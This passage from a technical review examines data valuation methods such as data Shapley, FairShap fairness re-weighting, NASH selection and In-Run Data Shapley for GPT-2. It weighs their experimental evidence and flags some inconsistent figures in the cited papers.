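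The outer sum runs over $m$ clean reference examples. In practice, each training step takes a trial step with the current example weights, adjusts those weights to reduce the reference loss after the trial, and repeats the step with the new weights. An example's weight rises if its gradient points the same way as the reference examples' gradients and falls if it points the opposite way. The adjustments shrink as the model approaches the best solution, so the method has a stopping point, which Shapley values lack. It also needs one longer training run instead of thousands of short ones, but it works only for models trained with gradients.

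The reference set matters at least as much here as it does for Shapley values. Wu, Stein and colleagues trained a small network on 600 artificial points, 60% of them with flipped labels, using only six clean examples to set the weights. With randomly chosen clean examples, test accuracy was 62.9%. With six examples chosen to produce large adjustments of the weights, it was 87.1%. (The caption to the same experiment gives 56.3% and 92.0%.)

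### Weights for fairness

All these methods aim to lower the loss or match the target data more closely. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver's FairShap instead aims to reduce the difference in a classifier's error rates between two groups of people. *FairSHAP*, with "SHAP" in capitals, is an unrelated method that changes features in the training data instead of weighting the examples.

FairShap uses two standard definitions of fairness. Equal opportunity holds if both groups have the same true positive rate, so that people with good credit, for instance, are equally likely to get a correct prediction whether they are men or women. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which here means that men and women with bad credit are equally likely to pass as good risks. For an advantaged group $a$ and a disadvantaged group $b$, the gaps are

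$$\text{EOp} = \text{TPR}_a - \text{TPR}_b, \qquad \text{EOdds} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\text{TPR}_a - \text{TPR}_b) + (\text{FPR}_a - \text{FPR}_b)\big]$$

The second formula is a loose measure, because the two differences can have opposite signs and cancel out.

An example's value for each gap comes from group averages of its row in the training-by-reference matrix. False positive rates can be handled the same way as true positive rates, since a false positive rate is one minus the accuracy on the negative cases.

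A high value for accuracy is good, but a high value for a gap means that the example widens it, so Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver reverse the sign of the gap values before computing weights. If a record adds 0.002 to the true positive rate for men and 0.005 to the rate for women, its value for the gap is −0.003. Reversing the sign gives +0.003, so the record gets a higher weight. Nothing in the procedure stops the weights from overshooting and creating a gap in the other direction. One way to check would be to blend the computed weights with equal weights in several proportions and test each blend on labelled data.

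### Results on tables of people

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver tested the weights on three datasets: German credit records, the Adult census data (predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year) and the COMPAS data on reoffending. The final model was a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees. They repeated everything on 50 random splits into training, reference and test data. The table gives average results on the test data, with sex as the protected characteristic. Macro-F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores, so a model can't do well on it by ignoring the rarer class.

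| Dataset | Weights | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Equal | 0.697 | 0.519 | 0.185 |
| German | Group weights | 0.695 | 0.514 | 0.123 |
| German | Accuracy values | 0.700 | 0.507 | 0.184 |
| German | FairShap | 0.686 | 0.477 | 0.002 |
| Adult | Equal | 0.803 | 0.680 | 0.278 |
| Adult | Group weights | 0.790 | 0.684 | 0.001 |
| Adult | Accuracy values | 0.804 | 0.681 | 0.279 |
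| Adult | FairShap | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | Equal | 0.666 | 0.662 | 0.199 |
| COMPAS | Group weights | 0.664 | 0.660 | 0.038 |
| COMPAS | Accuracy values | 0.667 | 0.662 | 0.198 |
| COMPAS | FairShap | 0.663 | 0.659 | 0.036 |

FairShap has its clearest lead on the German data, where it cut the gap from 0.185 to 0.002. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver describe this as a 93-fold improvement, but the lower figure is 0.002 ± 0.031, so the ratio means little. With an average this close to zero and that much variation, the gap must have favoured men in some splits and women in others. If the ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, as they are in the paper's plots, the gap in a single split was typically about 0.09 in one direction or the other, which is about half the original gap.

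Re-weighting also lowered macro-F1 on the German data, from 0.519 to 0.477. A rule that called everybody a good risk would have an accuracy of 0.70, a macro-F1 of 0.41 and no gap. The re-weighted model lies between the original model and that rule.

With age as the protected characteristic, the model may have predicted good credit for everybody in some splits. The gap fell from 0.345 to 0.003, but the reported macro-F1 of 0.353 is incompatible with the reported accuracy of 0.681, since a two-class model with that accuracy must have a macro-F1 of at least about 0.40. Predicting good credit for everybody can leave the F1 score for bad credit undefined, and the software may have recorded the whole macro-F1 as zero in those splits, which could explain the discrepancy.

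On the Adult data, group weights did about as well as FairShap, and they require only counting. The groups differ far more there than in the German data. Few women earn more than $50,000, so those who do get a group weight of 2.19, while the men who do get 0.79. The German group weights are all between 0.85 and 1.08, probably too close to 1 to change the model much. On COMPAS, the two methods were again nearly tied in the table, although a version of FairShap that values examples for equal opportunity reduced the gap to 0.007. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver acknowledge that group weights are very competitive.

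Weights based on accuracy values changed accuracy by at most 0.003 in any of the six comparisons (three datasets, with two protected characteristics each). This is not surprising, because the reference and training data came from the same source. The ideal density ratio is therefore 1 for every example, and the weights had no mismatch to correct. The weights could still have helped by suppressing mislabelled records, but any such benefit was too small to see. Min-max scaling may also have made the weights too similar to have much effect. On the German data, accuracy values were higher for people with good credit, who make up 70% of the reference set. This would explain why macro-F1 fell slightly while accuracy rose.

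How much accuracy a model loses when it is made fairer depends on the data. When Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver raised the blend parameter $a$ from 0 to 1, the German models lost accuracy as they became fairer. For COMPAS by sex and Adult by race, the gaps shrank with little loss of accuracy. *FairShap*, the 2023 version, notes that there is no known proof that re-weighting preserves accuracy.

They also tried deleting examples instead of re-weighting them, removing those with the worst fairness values in steps of 0.5% until 15% were gone. This required training 45,000 models, including those for the comparison methods. The models became noticeably fairer after they removed about 5% of the COMPAS data or 10% of the German data. A relatively small part of the training data seems to account for much of the gap in these datasets.

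### Results on faces

The re-weighting had more to correct in an experiment where the reference set and the training data came from different sources. To classify people's sex from photographs, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver trained a network on CelebA, used it to compute the features for the nearest-neighbour values, and then fine-tuned it on 9,525 weighted photographs from LFWA. The reference set was 17,349 photographs from FairFace, a more balanced dataset. The table shows the accuracy on other FairFace photographs.

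| Training data | All | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA only | 0.759 | 0.580 | 0.918 |
| LFWA, equal weights | 0.772 | 0.635 | 0.896 |
| LFWA, accuracy values | 0.793 | 0.742 | 0.839 |
| LFWA, fairness values | 0.799 | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| FairFace | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.913 |

Weighting by accuracy values raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, compared with at most 0.3 on the tabular data. Weighting by fairness values raised accuracy by 2.7 points and nearly closed the gap between women and men, partly by making the model worse at recognising men.

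The difference between the two kinds of value is harder to interpret. Since sex is both the label and the protected characteristic, the fairness value is the average of an example's effects on accuracy for women and for men. A higher fairness value is better here, so its sign doesn't need to be reversed. The accuracy value averages the same two effects, but with weights of 47% for women and 53% for men, because 53% of the reference photographs show men. The two sets of values should therefore be similar. Some of the difference in results may be due to chance variation between training runs, which the paper doesn't quantify.

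Class balance may explain much of the improvement with either kind of value. Women make up 22% of the LFWA training photographs. The fairness values were mostly positive for women's photographs and mostly zero or negative for men's, so the weights shifted the balance towards women. As in Ghorbani and Zou's face experiment, the comparison doesn't include a model trained on classes balanced without using data values.

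Training on FairFace gave an accuracy of 0.909, so re-weighting LFWA closed only about a fifth of the gap between 0.772 and that figure. The FairFace model was trained on 86,744 photographs, five times as many as the reference set contained, so its accuracy doesn't show what training on the reference set alone could have achieved. The reference set was nearly twice the size of the LFWA training set, although Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver describe FairFace as small and LFWA as large. The size of the reference set makes the case for training directly on the target labels even stronger here than it was for the 400 lesion images.

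## When does choosing data by Shapley value beat choosing at random?

Someone who can train on or pay for only $k$ of $n$ examples will often rank them by data Shapley value and keep the top $k$. This picks the subset of size $k$ with the largest sum of values, so it finds the best training data only if subsets with larger sums also produce better models. Efficiency guarantees that the values add up to the right total for the whole training set, but it guarantees nothing about smaller subsets.

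In the earlier case with near-copies $a$ and $b$ and a different example $c$, the sums are a poor guide to the improvements:

| Training data | Sum of values | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ alone, or $b$ alone | 0.117 | 0.2 |
| $c$ alone | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.233 | 0.2 |
| $a$ and $c$, or $b$ and $c$ | 0.283 | 0.4 |

Whether top-$k$ selection beats random selection here depends on how many examples we keep. If we keep two, top-$k$ selection picks $c$ and one of the copies, which together score 0.9, while a random pair averages 0.83. If we keep only one, it picks $c$, which scores 0.6, while a random single example averages 0.67.

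### Experiments for and against

Ghorbani and Zou tested their Shapley values by removing patients from the training data one at a time and retraining. They predicted breast and skin cancer from 285 features, with 1,000 training patients for each disease. Logistic regression trained on all 1,000 patients had an accuracy on held-out patients of 68.7% for breast cancer and 56.4% for skin cancer. Accuracy fell when they removed the highest-valued patients first, and rose when they removed the lowest-valued first. Only removing the lowest-valued first tests top-$k$ selection, because it leaves the patients with the highest values. Removing the highest-valued first shows that low-valued patients make a poor training set.

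In the experiment with new patients, choosing patients by predicted Shapley value worked better than choosing them by leave-one-out value or at random. Adding patients with low predicted Shapley values could make the model worse.

In *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value*, Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) repeated the removal experiments on chest X-rays. They valued 2,000 training images against a reference set of 500 and tested on another 610. Pneumonia was the label for 10% of the training images and about half of the reference and test images. Removing the lowest-valued images improved accuracy and recall (the share of pneumonia cases the model finds), while removing images at random had little effect.

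Three radiologists then relabelled 300 of the training images. They found 65 wrong labels among the 100 lowest-valued images, 22 among the 100 highest-valued and 20 among 100 random ones. The highest-valued images had about as many wrong labels as the random ones, but all 100 had pneumonia labels, which were much less reliable in this collection than other labels. All 13 of the pneumonia labels in the lowest-valued group were wrong.

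The values were good for finding bad images to remove, but useless for top-$k$ selection of the best 5%. The top 100 images are all labeled pneumonia, so a model trained only on them would label every X-ray pneumonia. It would be right for 306 of the 610 test images, no better than random guessing.

The benchmark *OpenDataVal* also tests how well valuation methods weed out bad examples. It uses data with 20% wrong labels. One experiment removes the highest-valued examples first, and the other adds the lowest-valued first, so both train the model on the lowest-valued examples. Most valuation methods produced worse training sets than random selection did, as intended, but this doesn't show that the highest-valued examples make a good training set.

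Kwon and Zou came closer to testing that. They trained on a quarter of the data, drawing each example with probability proportional to its value and never drawing those with negative values. Average accuracy over 15 datasets was 74.9% with data Shapley, 72.2% with uniform random draws, 75.7% with Beta Shapley and 56.4% with leave-one-out. Data Shapley beat random draws on 14 of the 15 datasets, although on some the lead was under one percentage point. Wang, Yang and colleagues are therefore too harsh when they cite this study, in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, as one where data Shapley did no better than random.

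Choosing by Shapley value also beat choosing at random in *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure* (2025), where the party choosing the data sees only noisy versions of it. Keeping the 60% of the data with the highest estimated values reached the target accuracy of 69.6% after about 25 rounds of estimation, while random subsets did not reach it consistently.

The clearest null results come from Wang, Yang and colleagues' own experiments. They used logistic regression to value 200 training examples from each of several tabular datasets against 2,000 reference examples, and scored 50,000 random subsets of each size. With the original labels, top-$k$ selection was at best slightly better than the average random subset and sometimes worse. When they flipped a large share of the labels, it matched or beat the best of the 50,000. They scored every subset on the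 same reference examples that had determined the values. This favours the Shapley selection, so its weak results with the original labels are stronger evidence against it.

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, compared nine existing methods, including random selection, on eight datasets. When each method selected 500 examples, random selection came second on three datasets, ahead of data Shapley. On problems small enough to compute the best possible order of examples exactly, the best existing method fell 8% to 24% short of that order.

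### Identical values from different data

Wang, Yang and colleagues explain the failures with a theorem. Suppose that somebody wants to know which of two training subsets, $S_1$ and $S_2$, gives the better model, and may look only at the data Shapley values. A test is any rule that turns the values into an answer, possibly with some randomness. Its true negative rate is its lowest probability of answering correctly over all scoring rules $V$ under which $S_1$ is at least as good. Its true positive rate is the same for all $V$ under which $S_2$ is better. For every test,

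$$\text{true negative rate} + \text{true positive rate} \le 1$$

A coin flip already achieves 1, with a half from each.

The reason is that very different scores can give the same Shapley values. In the paper's example, three clients contribute data to a shared model. The reference examples come in equal numbers from three sources, A, B and C, and the model handles examples from a source correctly if its training data includes that source. In the first case, each client holds data from a different source. In the second, clients 1 and 2 each hold data from both A and B, while client 3 holds data only from C.

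| Clients included | Score, first case | Score, second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 alone, or 2 alone | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 alone | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

In the first case, every client adds 1/3 to any group, so each has a value of 1/3. In the second case, client 1 adds 2/3 to the empty set, nothing to client 2, 2/3 to client 3, and nothing to clients 2 and 3 together. The averages for groups of size 0, 1 and 2 are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so client 1's value is their mean, 1/3. Client 3 always adds 1/3, so all three values are the same as in the first case. A buyer who can afford two clients should avoid choosing 1 and 2 together in the second case, while any pair is equally good in the first, but the buyer can't tell from the values which case applies.

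The two columns of scores differ by 1/3 wherever exactly one of clients 1 and 2 is present, and are equal everywhere else. This difference is itself a game. Whichever of the two clients arrives first adds 1/3, and the other removes it. Each is equally likely to come first, so both have a value of zero in this game. Adding any multiple of this game therefore changes the scores without changing any Shapley value. The general proof uses similar games for larger groups and makes the multiple large enough to reverse the comparison between $S_1$ and $S_2$. This needs at least three examples, because with two, the difference between their values always equals the difference between their scores. Leave-one-out and Banzhaf values have the same limitation.

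### When the ranking is right

Wang, Yang and colleagues also prove two positive results. Suppose a dataset consists of $k$ clean examples and some bad ones, and that replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers the score, whatever else is in the training set. Then the $k$ highest-valued examples are the clean ones (apart from ties), and no other subset of size $k$ does better. This result fits the experiments with flipped labels, but it covers only subsets of size $k$, so it doesn't help choose the best half of the clean data. The condition can also fail in practice. Some of the chest X-rays with wrong pneumonia labels had very high values, apparently because they showed other abnormalities and the training set had few real cases of pneumonia.

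The second result covers every size but restricts the score. A function is monotonically transformed modular if

$$V(S) = f\Big(w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\Big)$$

where each example has a fixed weight $w_i$ and $f$ never decreases. Replacing an example with one of higher weight then never lowers the score. The difference between two examples' Shapley values is a weighted average of the effects of such replacements, so the values put the examples in the order of their weights, and the top $k$ are the best $k$ for every $k$.

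The case with $a$, $b$ and $c$ doesn't have this form, because $b$ is a copy of $a$ and so redundant. Example $a$ alone scores higher than $c$ alone, so $a$ and $b$ would both need larger weights than $c$. The pair $a$ and $b$ would then have to score at least as high as the pair $a$ and $c$, but the first pair scores 0.7 and the second 0.9.

A kernel classifier has this form when there is only one reference example. Each training example adds weight to its own label, depending on how similar it is to the reference example, and the prediction is correct if the weights for the right label outweigh the others. The similarities are different for a second reference example, so the weights are too. An average over many reference examples therefore usually doesn't have this form, even when the result for each example does.

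To predict whether top-$k$ selection will work, Wang, Yang and colleagues fit a function of this form to the scores of sampled subsets and measure how much of the variance it fails to explain. They made 200 versions of each dataset, with between 0% and 50% of the labels flipped, and selected 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the data. Selection tended to work better when the function fit better. They call this correlation clear and strong but give no coefficient. When the fit was poor, selection quality varied widely.

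Since the versions of a dataset differed mainly in how many labels were wrong, the fit may have mostly measured label noise. The researchers are less sure that it can compare datasets from different fields. The check is also roundabout, because anyone who has the 40,000 scored subsets it uses can train one more model on the top $k$ examples and see how it compares.

Chi and colleagues relate failure to redundancy through a quantity called curvature. It applies when extra data never hurts and brings diminishing returns:

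$$c = 1 - \min_i \frac{V(D) - V(D \setminus \{i\})}{V(\{i\}) - V(\emptyset)}$$

Let $c$ be the largest fraction of its initial contribution that any example loses when it is added last instead of first. Top-$k$ selection provably achieves at least $(1-c)^2$ of the best possible improvement for its size. If every example still adds 70% of its initial contribution when added last, the guarantee is 49%. But a single example made superfluous by an exact copy gives $c = 1$, which reduces the guarantee to zero. In a large dataset, most examples add next to nothing when added last, so $c$ will be close to 1. The theorem suggests why redundant data might be a problem but doesn't show that it is one, because top-$k$ selection can still succeed when the guarantee is zero.

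### NASH: one value per reference example

Tian, Fan and colleagues, in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, keep the Shapley values but replace top-$k$ selection. Their method, NASH, works as follows:

1. Compute the value $\Phi_{ij}$ of each training example $i$ for each reference example $j$. This is the training-by-reference matrix.
2. For a candidate subset $S$, add up its members' values separately for each reference example, which gives the sums $s_j = \sum_{i \in S} \Phi_{ij}$.
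3. Pass each sum through a concave function, one that rises more and more slowly, and add the results:

$$\text{objective}(S) = \sum_j -e^{-\lambda s_j}$$

4. Start with no data. Add the training example that raises this objective the most, and repeat until the subset has $k$ members.

The number $\lambda > 0$, which the user has to tune, sets how quickly the benefit of more support for a reference example levels off. The curve assumes that the model gets a reference example right once the example's sum passes some threshold. The thresholds are unknown, so the function represents the probability that the sum has passed the threshold.

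The three clients show what averaging loses. Treating each source as one reference example, the matrix is:

| Client | First case: A, B, C | Second case: A, B, C | Average in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 |

The two cases have the same averages but different rows. In the second case, clients 1 and 2 together have sums of 1, 1 and 0 for the three sources, while clients 1 and 3 have 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Both sets total 2, so a method that adds or averages the sums scores the two pairs equally. With $\lambda = 1$, the objective is −1.74 for clients 1 and 2 and −1.58 for clients 1 and 3, so NASH ranks the pair that covers all three sources higher. The difference between the two objectives is $(1 - e^{-\lambda/2})^2$, which is positive for every $\lambda$. In the first case all pairs tie, as they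 should.

The result depends on applying the concave function before averaging. If the function were applied after averaging, it would act on a single number per subset, and the subset with the largest sum of ordinary Shapley values would again score highest. Replacing the concave function with a linear one would also bring back top-$k$ selection.

NASH can also be seen as re-weighting the reference set as it goes along. When the values are small, adding training example $i$ raises the objective by about

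$$\lambda \sum_j e^{-\lambda s_j}\, \Phi_{ij}$$

This is the example's ordinary Shapley value, up to a constant, except that reference examples with little support so far count for more. One drawback is that a reference example with a wrong label gets negative support from good training data, so its weight keeps growing and it pulls the selection towards examples that share its error. Tian, Fan and colleagues tested NASH with wrong training labels but not with wrong reference labels.

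### How good is the evidence for NASH?

Tian, Fan and colleagues justify the thresholds by assuming that, for any one reference example, a training example either never turns a right prediction into a wrong one or never turns a wrong one into a right one. In 10,000 sampled contributions for each pair of examples from one dataset, the median rate of violations across the training examples was 0.025%. That rate includes contributions of zero, which can't violate the assumption. Adding one example seldom changes a prediction, so the rate among the contributions that did change one must be higher.

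From this assumption they derive a guarantee that a threshold on the sum $s_j$ correctly separates subsets that get reference example $j$ right from subsets that get it wrong, with an error probability of at most

$$\delta = e^{-3\gamma^2 / (24\mathcal{V} \,+\, 4\gamma\,\phi_{\max})}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the difference between the average sums of the two kinds of subset, $\mathcal{V}$ is the variance of the sum over random subsets, and $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value in the column.

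This guarantee is weak where it would be most useful. If a share $p$ of random subsets gets the reference example right, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that $\gamma^2 \le \mathcal{V}/(p(1-p))$, so $\delta$ can't be smaller than $e^{-1/(8p(1-p))}$. For a reference example that half the random subsets get right, that is 0.61, which is worse than a coin flip. The formula can give an error below 5% only if more than 95% of random subsets agree on the prediction, and then the choice of data hardly matters. In one worked example, Tian, Fan and colleagues put $\delta$ at about 0.004, but the numbers they print give 0.50. (The proof also uses an inequality for independent variables after conditioning on the outcome, which makes them dependent.)

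The case for NASH therefore depends on the experiments. The main classification tasks were:

| Task | Model | Examples to choose from | Reference examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tabular datasets | Logistic regression | 200 each | 2,000 each |
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | 8,530 | 1,066 |
| Recognising paraphrases | BERT | 3,668 | 1,725 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Llama-2-7B | 2,490 | 277 |

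Tian, Fan and colleagues used the kernel approximation FreeShap to compute Shapley values for two language models, BERT (2018) and Llama-2-7B (2023, seven billion parameters). They then fine-tuned the models on the selected data.

On all of these tasks, NASH beat random selection and plain top-$k$ selection at every size, though the paper plots the results as curves and doesn't give numbers for the gains. Plain selection sometimes did worse than random, but it did better on two of the three language tasks, which the researchers attribute to the mixed quality of the data. When they flipped up to 30% of the training labels, plain selection improved relative to random, and NASH stayed ahead of both. NASH also did well on regression tasks and with Banzhaf values in place of Shapley values. Replacing its concave function with a linear one made the results worse, so the gain came at least partly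 from the concavity.

Once the matrix was available, choosing 10,000 of 20,000 training examples with 5,000 reference examples took 53 seconds. If every value in the matrix is at least zero, picking one example at a time achieves at least 63% of the best possible objective. That condition rarely holds for classifiers, because a training example usually harms predictions for classes other than its own. But the selected subsets still had much better objectives than any of 100,000 random subsets.

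The main weakness of these comparisons is that they measure accuracy on the reference set. Random selection doesn't use that set, plain Shapley selection uses one average per training example, and NASH uses every entry in the matrix. NASH can therefore overfit the reference examples the most, so its lead may be smaller on new data. The risk seems greatest for the Llama task, which has only 277 reference examples. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, this kind of overfitting made some methods worse than random selection. Measuring accuracy on a held-out test set would settle the question with little extra work.

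It is also unclear how much the Shapley values contribute, because Chi and colleagues get a similar effect without them. They link each training example to the nearby reference examples with the same label, then repeatedly pick the training example that adds the most newly linked ones. Selecting 500 examples this way gave an average accuracy of 82.8%, compared with 82.0% for plain Shapley selection. Tian, Fan and colleagues compare NASH with other ways of scoring single examples, but not with a method of this kind.

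### Worst cases, real scores and training weights

The guessing theorem rules out any test that uses only the $n$ averaged values and works for every conceivable scoring rule. It leaves open tests that use more information or work for only some scoring rules. Its rates are worst cases, so a test that gave the right answer for every scoring rule that arises in practice, but failed on one unusual exception, could still do no better than a coin flip by this standard.

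The proof also lets scores grow without limit, while accuracy stays between 0 and 1. Within that range, very unequal values are informative. If three examples have values of 1, 0 and 0, the first must add exactly 1 to every subset, so it is the best one to keep. The ambiguity can remain when scores are limited to this range, as with the three clients, but their values are equal, which is the hardest case for a ranking.

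Tian, Fan and colleagues respond to the theorem by arguing that real scores come from datasets and learning algorithms, so they are far from arbitrary. The results with wrong labels support them, because a wrong label tends to hurt whatever else is in the training set, and its low average contribution is therefore a fair summary. Clean examples lack this consistency because their usefulness depends on what the other examples already cover. NASH does not refute the theorem, because it uses more information than the theorem allows. It also relies on each column of the matrix being well behaved, since the theorem applies even to a single reference example.

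Training weights have the same problem when they come from single averaged values, as in Ghorbani and Zou's method. Any formula that converts the averages into weights must give all three clients the same weight in both cases. Equal weights suit the first case, but in the second they make sources A and B each count twice as much as C. Weights of 0.75 for clients 1 and 2 and 1.5 for client 3 would be better. The harm is milder than with selection because every source stays in the training data, and in this example the full dataset already scores 1. The harm would be greater if the data from C were scarce or noisy.

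The matrix has enough information to distinguish the two cases. One could in principle use NASH's objective to set weights, by multiplying each example's row by its weight before adding up the columns. Tian, Fan and colleagues tested only weights of one and zero, keeping or dropping each example.

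## Can the values guide the training of language models?

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Developers pretrain the model on a huge general collection of text and then often fine-tune it on a smaller set for particular tasks. Data values could help choose text for both stages, but nobody can retrain a large model on thousands of subsets. Even GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with only 124 million parameters, takes about four days to train on one A100 graphics processor. A thousand retrainings would take about 11 years on that processor, and valuing hundreds of thousands of texts would require far more than a thousand.

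The four-day figure comes from the 2024 preprint of a paper whose method avoids retraining. In the published version, *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2025) also point out that developers usually adjust the learning rate and batch size to the amount of data. Anyone who retrains on subsets must therefore decide whether a model trained on a tenth of the data keeps the full model's settings, and the Shapley values depend on that choice.

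### Valuing data within one update

Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, treats each training step as a small game. At step $t$, the model has parameters $\theta_t$ and receives a batch of examples. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of example $i$'s loss and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient of the reference loss $L_{\text{ref}}$, both at $\theta_t$. The score of a subset $S$ of the batch is the fall in reference loss if only $S$ takes part in the update:

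$$V_t(S) = L_{\text{ref}}(\theta_t) - L_{\text{ref}}\Big(\theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{i \in S} g_i\Big) \approx \eta_t \sum_{i \in S} g_{\text{ref}} \cdot g_i$$

The approximation treats the loss as a straight slope over one step, which is reasonable when the learning rate $\eta_t$ is small. Each example then adds the same amount to every subset it joins, so that amount is its Shapley value. Because Shapley values are additive, the value for the whole run is the sum over the steps in which the example appeared:

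$$\phi_i = \sum_{t:\, i \in B_t} \eta_t\; g_{\text{ref}}(\theta_t) \cdot g_i(\theta_t)$$

where $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$. (Wang, Mittal and colleagues print the formula with a minus sign, which makes helpful data negative, but in their experiments negative values mark harmful data.)

This formula does not depend on how the Shapley value weights subsets. When an example adds the same amount to every subset, its leave-one-out and Banzhaf values equal its Shapley value. The formula also matches the ideal form of TracIn, a score that Pruthi and colleagues derived in 2020 without game theory.

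A more accurate version includes the curvature of the reference loss, through its matrix of second derivatives $H$:

$$\phi_i^{(t)} = \eta_t\, g_{\text{ref}} \cdot g_i - \frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\, g_i^\top H \sum_{j \in B_t} g_j$$

The extra term divides the interaction of each pair of examples equally between the two. It lowers the value of an example whose gradient resembles those of many others in the batch.

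For a model with two parameters, suppose that the reference loss is $\tfrac12(\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2)$ and the parameters are currently $(1, 1)$. The reference gradient is then also $(1, 1)$. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a batch of four examples, the values are:

| Example | Gradient | Dot product with reference gradient | First-order value | Second-order value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
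| $b$, a copy of $a$ | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| $c$ | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| $d$, mislabelled | (−0.5, −0.5) | −1 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Sum | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The update moves the parameters to $(0.7, 0.9)$, and the reference loss falls from 1 to 0.65. The second-order values add up to exactly this fall because the loss is quadratic. The first-order values overstate the fall and give the copies as much credit as $c$.

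### One run instead of all possible models

Ordinary data Shapley values average over models trained on every possible subset of the data. In-Run values measure how an example affected one model during that model's training run. Wang, Mittal and colleagues present this as an advantage for anyone who wants to explain or debug a specific model. It also removes the noise between training runs, because the values are based on only one run.

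Identical texts can therefore get different values when one comes later in training. If another copy of $a$ arrives in the next batch, the reference gradient has by then shrunk to $(0.7, 0.9)$, and the new copy's first-order value is 0.14 instead of 0.20. In the GPT-2 experiments, values shrank towards zero as training went on.

Every step in a subset's summed score starts from parameters that the full dataset produced. The sum is therefore not quite the loss change over a whole run that used only that subset, although Wang, Mittal and colleagues describe it that way. Without example $a$, the model would have had different parameters by the next step, and the other examples would have had different effects. A negative In-Run value therefore doesn't prove that the model would have been better without the example. Wang, Mittal and colleagues also write that In-Run values are suited to interpreting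 a particular model, while judging data quality calls for values that don't depend on a particular run. Their main experiment nevertheless uses In-Run values to clean data for a new run.

### Cleaning a pretraining collection

Calculating a separate gradient for every text would slow training badly. Wang, Mittal and colleagues avoid this with an identity for the linear layers that make up most of a language model. For a single input, the gradient of such a layer is the outer product of the layer's input $a_i$ and the gradient at its output $b_i$, so

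$$g_i \cdot g_j = (a_i \cdot a_j)(b_i \cdot b_j)$$

Ordinary training already computes these vectors. If the reference examples go through the model together with the training batch, the dot products need almost no further work. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, two short dot products replace one over 2.4 million numbers. (Text has many positions per example, which requires a matrix version of the same identity.)

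GPT-2 small processed 76.2 texts per second in ordinary training, 70.5 with first-order values and 34.4 with second-order values. When the gradients were computed separately, the rates for first-order and second-order values were 4.2 and 1.8. The shortcut that avoids separate gradients is thus 17 to 19 times faster, although the speedup given in the paper's text is more than 30 times.

To check the approximation, Wang, Mittal and colleagues took a single step with 16 texts and estimated the step's exact Shapley values from 1,000 random orders. The rank correlation between the approximate values and these estimates was 0.99 at a learning rate of 0.0006, the highest they used in training, and 0.79 at a rate about eight times higher. The check assumes plain gradient descent, but they trained the models with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer, which rescales the step for each parameter. The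 computed values therefore needn't add up to the real run's improvement, which weakens the claim that the values measure each text's contribution to that specific model.

For the cleaning experiment, they drew about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, papers, code and other text, and used the Pile's own validation set as the reference set. They trained GPT-2 small for 20,000 steps and deleted the texts with negative values, which made up about 16% of those the model had seen. They then trained a new model on the rest for 10,000 steps, and it needed about 25% fewer steps to reach a test loss of 3.75. Cleaning with influence functions also helped, but slightly less. A test on Pythia-410M, which has 410 million parameters, gave similar results.

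The experiment is smaller than the figure of 10 billion tokens suggests. With 16 texts of up to 1,024 tokens per step, the first run valued about 320,000 texts, or at most 330 million tokens. Cleaning the data also took more steps than it saved. The valuation ran for 20,000 steps. If the new model reached the target loss within its 10,000 steps, the original needed at most about 13,300, so the cleaning saved at most about 3,300. It would save steps overall only if the cleaned data were used in several later runs.

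Some of the worst texts were blank space, long strings of digits, or symbols left over from web crawling. A few simple rules could probably have caught those, and comparing the method with such rules would show how much the gradients added. Other texts with negative values looked normal. Wang, Mittal and colleagues suspect that these differed from the texts in the reference set, and they leave designing a representative reference set to future work.

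They also tracked the values through the first 10,000 steps, with a mathematical text as the reference. Papers from the arXiv repository contributed far more than their share of the collection. The values of general web pages were positive for the first few steps, then turned negative, and ended near zero. A single weight per text can't describe a contribution that changes sign during training, which is a reason to choose new weights at each step.

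In a separate copyright test, Wang, Mittal and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write texts that resembled a training text to different degrees. One set of references shared only its topic. For example, when the training text was an encyclopaedia article about a band, GPT-4 wrote a story about a violinist discovering jazz. Averaged over three such sets, the original text still ranked about 142nd to 146th out of 320,000 by In-Run value, but about 20,900th by word overlap. They conclude that some copyright owners should receive royalties even when a model's output doesn't copy their work. The ranks show influence beyond copying, but a high rank among 320,000 texts can still mean a tiny share of the credit.

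### Small classifiers and kernels for fine-tuning

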